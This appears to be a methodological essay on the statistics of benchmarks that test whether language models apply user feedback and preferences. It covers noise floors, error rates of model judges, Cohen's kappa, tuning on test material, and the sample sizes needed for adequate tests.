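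The usual formula for an interval fails most clearly when a test finds no errors. In the human check of *PairPref*, both annotators confirmed the original labels of all 93 sampled pairs that Lu and colleagues had left unrevised. The formula gives 100% ± 0, which would mean that the rest of the benchmark can't contain any wrong labels. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, among other alternatives. One that initially treats every rate as equally likely gives 96% to 100%. That is more sensible, although Lu and colleagues presumably left those pairs unrevised because they had seen nothing wrong with them.

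A low rate of overgeneralization can still cause most of the harm, so when a test finds zero errors, it matters how many prompts it included. A tester who wants 95% confidence that a model misapplies a piece of feedback on fewer than 5% of out-of-scope prompts needs 59 such prompts without an error. For fewer than 1%, the tester needs 299. A model that adds an unwanted emoji to a third of its answers could still add none on six prompts.

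### The score of a model that has not changed

Because S_out uses absolute values, noise in the judge's scores raises it instead of averaging out. If a judge compares two answers from the same unchanged model on each prompt, and gives +0.5 or −0.5 on 20% of the prompts and 0 on the rest, S_out is 0.10. Adding prompts would only make that estimate more precise. The score an unchanged model gets is the noise floor.

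For feedback that a rule can score, the floor depends on how often the baseline complies by accident. If each of its answers complies with probability p, the chance that only one of two answers to the same prompt complies is 2p(1 − p). For example, if the baseline puts an emoji in 10% of its messages to friends, two versions of the same message would differ 18% of the time, so the floor is 0.18. On physics questions, where it never uses emojis, the floor is zero.

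*RLVF* had several sources of such noise. Stephan and colleagues sampled Mistral's answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of words partly random. They report the same setting for GPT-4, so the judge may have rated the same two answers differently on another run. A judge can also favor whichever answer it reads first, and Stephan and colleagues don't mention swapping the order. One step on the judge's five-point scale moves a score by 0.5, so a slight difference in judgment can change a score substantially.

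The C3PO paper reports no noise floor, but it was probably no higher than 0.133, the S_out of context distillation with negatives, because a trained model is unlikely to differ from the baseline less than the baseline differs from itself. A floor of 0.10 is possible, and would mean that about two thirds of C3PO's 0.150 was noise. The in-context method's score would contain less noise, because a random half-point added to a real change is as likely to reduce the absolute value as to increase it. C3PO's cut in overgeneralization would then be nearer to 90% than to the 70% calculated from the printed scores.

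To measure the floor, the tester does one extra run, sampling a second answer from the baseline model for every out-of-scope prompt, and gives both baseline answers to the judge as usual. Averaging several comparisons per prompt is less effective. In the example above, four independent comparisons would lower the floor only from 0.10 to about 0.08.

Setting the temperature to zero would make most repeated answers identical, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. It changes the model's behaviour and can turn randomness within each answer into larger differences between questions, which resampling can't reduce. At temperature zero, a model that would otherwise use an emoji 40% of the time might never use one, so the test would miss a rise from 10% to 40%.

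### How often the judge is wrong

A judge's errors have to be measured against human judgments. Yoon and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and one human annotator whether each of 300 outputs followed a given preference. DeepSeek-R1, the benchmark's judge, agreed with the annotator on 88.67% of them, and GPT-5-mini did on 84.00%. The two models agreed with each other on 92.67%.

Because every verdict was a yes or a no, we can work out from these figures that DeepSeek-R1 disagreed with the annotator on 34 outputs, and that GPT-5-mini gave the same verdict as DeepSeek-R1 on 30 of them. Either the annotator made many mistakes, or the two models make the same mistakes despite coming from different companies. A second person could judge those 30 outputs to find out which. Until then, a second model judge looks like a weak check on the first.

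An error rate of 11% can distort the results in a predictable way. If t is the share of true cases that a judge recognises and f is the share of other cases that it wrongly counts, then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

Suppose the judge, DeepSeek-R1, is wrong 11.33% of the time, both when a model applied a preference and when it didn't. A model that applied every fitting preference would then get an AAR of 88.67%. Six of the ten models scored between 86% and 89%, so they may have applied nearly all of them, with the judge missing about one in nine. Correcting for these errors would raise GPT-5.2's selectivity from 46 to 60 points. It would also lower Gemini 3 Pro's MR with the selectivity prompt from 12.8% to about 2%, which would mean that the prompt had nearly solved the problem.

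These corrected figures are only illustrations, because the errors may not be symmetric and some may be the annotator's. But they show why a single agreement rate isn't enough. A benchmark should also report how often its judge misses a real preference and how often it reports one that doesn't exist.

Agreement also means little when nearly all the cases are alike. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

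κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. When two people checked whether the requests in *PairPref* were natural and answerable, they agreed on 97.75% of 400 situations. One rejected three and the other rejected six, with none in common, so chance alone would have produced 97.77%, and kappa was −0.01. Out-of-scope prompts carry the same risk. If a model leaves 97% of those answers unchanged, a judge that always reports "no change" agrees with people 97% of the time and never detects overgeneralization. For DeepSeek-R1 on *BenchPreS*, where the sample was balanced, kappa was a respectable 0.773.

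*PairPref* uses DeepSeek V4 Flash to judge written answers, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked its judgments against people's. Their two annotators reviewed only the situations and candidate replies. The very low success rates for written answers depend on how well the judge distinguishes answers that use a preference implicitly from answers that don't use it at all.

The judge also scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from its own family, and might favour it because the phrasing is familiar. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the sixth-highest selectivity of eight models in the choosing test, which needs no judge, and the third-highest success rate in the writing test. Other models also ranked higher in the writing test under the same judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from fifth to first, and Qwen 3.8 Max from seventh to fourth. The results therefore neither show favouritism nor rule it out.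 Having people score a few hundred answers from every model would reveal whether the judge is more lenient towards DeepSeek. *BenchPreS* has a similar overlap, with DeepSeek-R1 judging DeepSeek V3.2.

This bias can't arise in *RLVF*, because GPT-4 compares two versions of Mistral. GPT-4's misreadings of the feedback can still affect the scores, however many prompts it judges.

### Tuning and testing on the same material

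Stephan and colleagues probably kept the ten feedbacks they had used for tuning in the final 100. If so, the results are slightly too good, but the effect on the average must be small. If a lucky choice of settings had raised the score on each of the ten by 0.1, the average over all 100 would rise by 0.01, much less than C3PO's lead of 0.09 over its closest rival in S_overall.

They also chose λ₁, the weight on general prompts, for its results on "our evaluation set", without saying whether that means the final test prompts. Again there was little to gain, since they found that C3PO was not very sensitive to this weight as long as it was above zero. More seriously, they describe a search over weights for C3PO but none for context distillation with negatives, the closest competing method, which also has a weight to set, so some of C3PO's lead could come from better tuning.

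The overlap in categories between training and test prompts matters more. C3PO trained the model to leave its answers unchanged on questions about "Data structures in various languages", then was tested on six more questions from that category. The in-context method involved no such training. A fairer test would train on 24 of the 32 categories and keep the other eight for testing.

Qiu made a similar mistake and corrected it. The first analysis kept templates separate but let 28 to 37 original questions appear on both sides of the split through easier or harder versions. When Qiu split the data by original question instead, the main prediction barely changed, from 3.48 to 3.49. Shared material doesn't always inflate a result, but Qiu had to repeat the analysis without it to find out.

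The experiment applied all 100 feedbacks to one seven-billion-parameter model, so it gives little evidence about how other models would behave. The finding that two feedbacks can be merged without loss rests on only ten pairs. If the change in S_in varied between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.15, ten pairs would give an interval of about ±0.11, so a loss of 0.1 could have gone undetected.

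### Whether a large effect needs a large test

A big enough difference can be clear even in a small sample. C3PO's reduction in S_out is a good example. The in-context method scored 0.503 and C3PO scored 0.150. The difference of 0.353 is about 12 times its standard error, which is about 0.029 even without pairing. Ten feedbacks would probably have been enough to detect it, with an interval for the difference from about 0.15 to 0.56.

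So chance doesn't explain the reduction, or C3PO's lead of 0.196 in S_in over context distillation with negatives. But it could explain the smaller differences in the same table. Those two methods differ in S_out by 0.017, with a standard error of 0.019, so we can't tell from this result which one changes less outside the scope.

A small standard error also doesn't rule out faults that affect every feedback in the same way. DPO, which lacks the imitation terms, had an S_out of 0.517. If those terms protected only the kinds of prompt that C3PO had trained on, most of the 35-point reduction could disappear on unfamiliar ones. The whole reduction is unlikely to disappear, because the general prompts were very varied and C3PO changed less on those too. But its size is unknown on new categories, or on a current model that judges relevance better from the prompt alone.

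### An adequate test set

The figures here assume the spreads estimated from *RLVF* and a correlation of 0.5 between methods. A test that could find a difference of 0.1 in S_in between two methods would need:

- About 110 feedbacks, from many different users, with ten in-scope prompts for each. With 192 prompts each, 70 feedbacks would do, but the judge would have to score about 12 times as many answers.
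- At least ten near-scope and ten general prompts per feedback, including categories that no training prompt came from.
- A separate group of feedbacks for choosing settings, with the same amount of tuning for every method.
- A second baseline answer to every out-of-scope prompt, to measure the noise floor with the same judge.
- Several hundred answers scored by at least two people, balanced between answers that follow the feedback and answers that don't. The tester should report misses and false alarms separately, for in-scope and out-of-scope prompts and for each model.
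- At least three models from different developers, and some trials in which one model has to follow ten or more feedbacks at once.
- Paired differences with intervals that resample whole feedbacks, and published scores for each feedback so that others can recalculate them.
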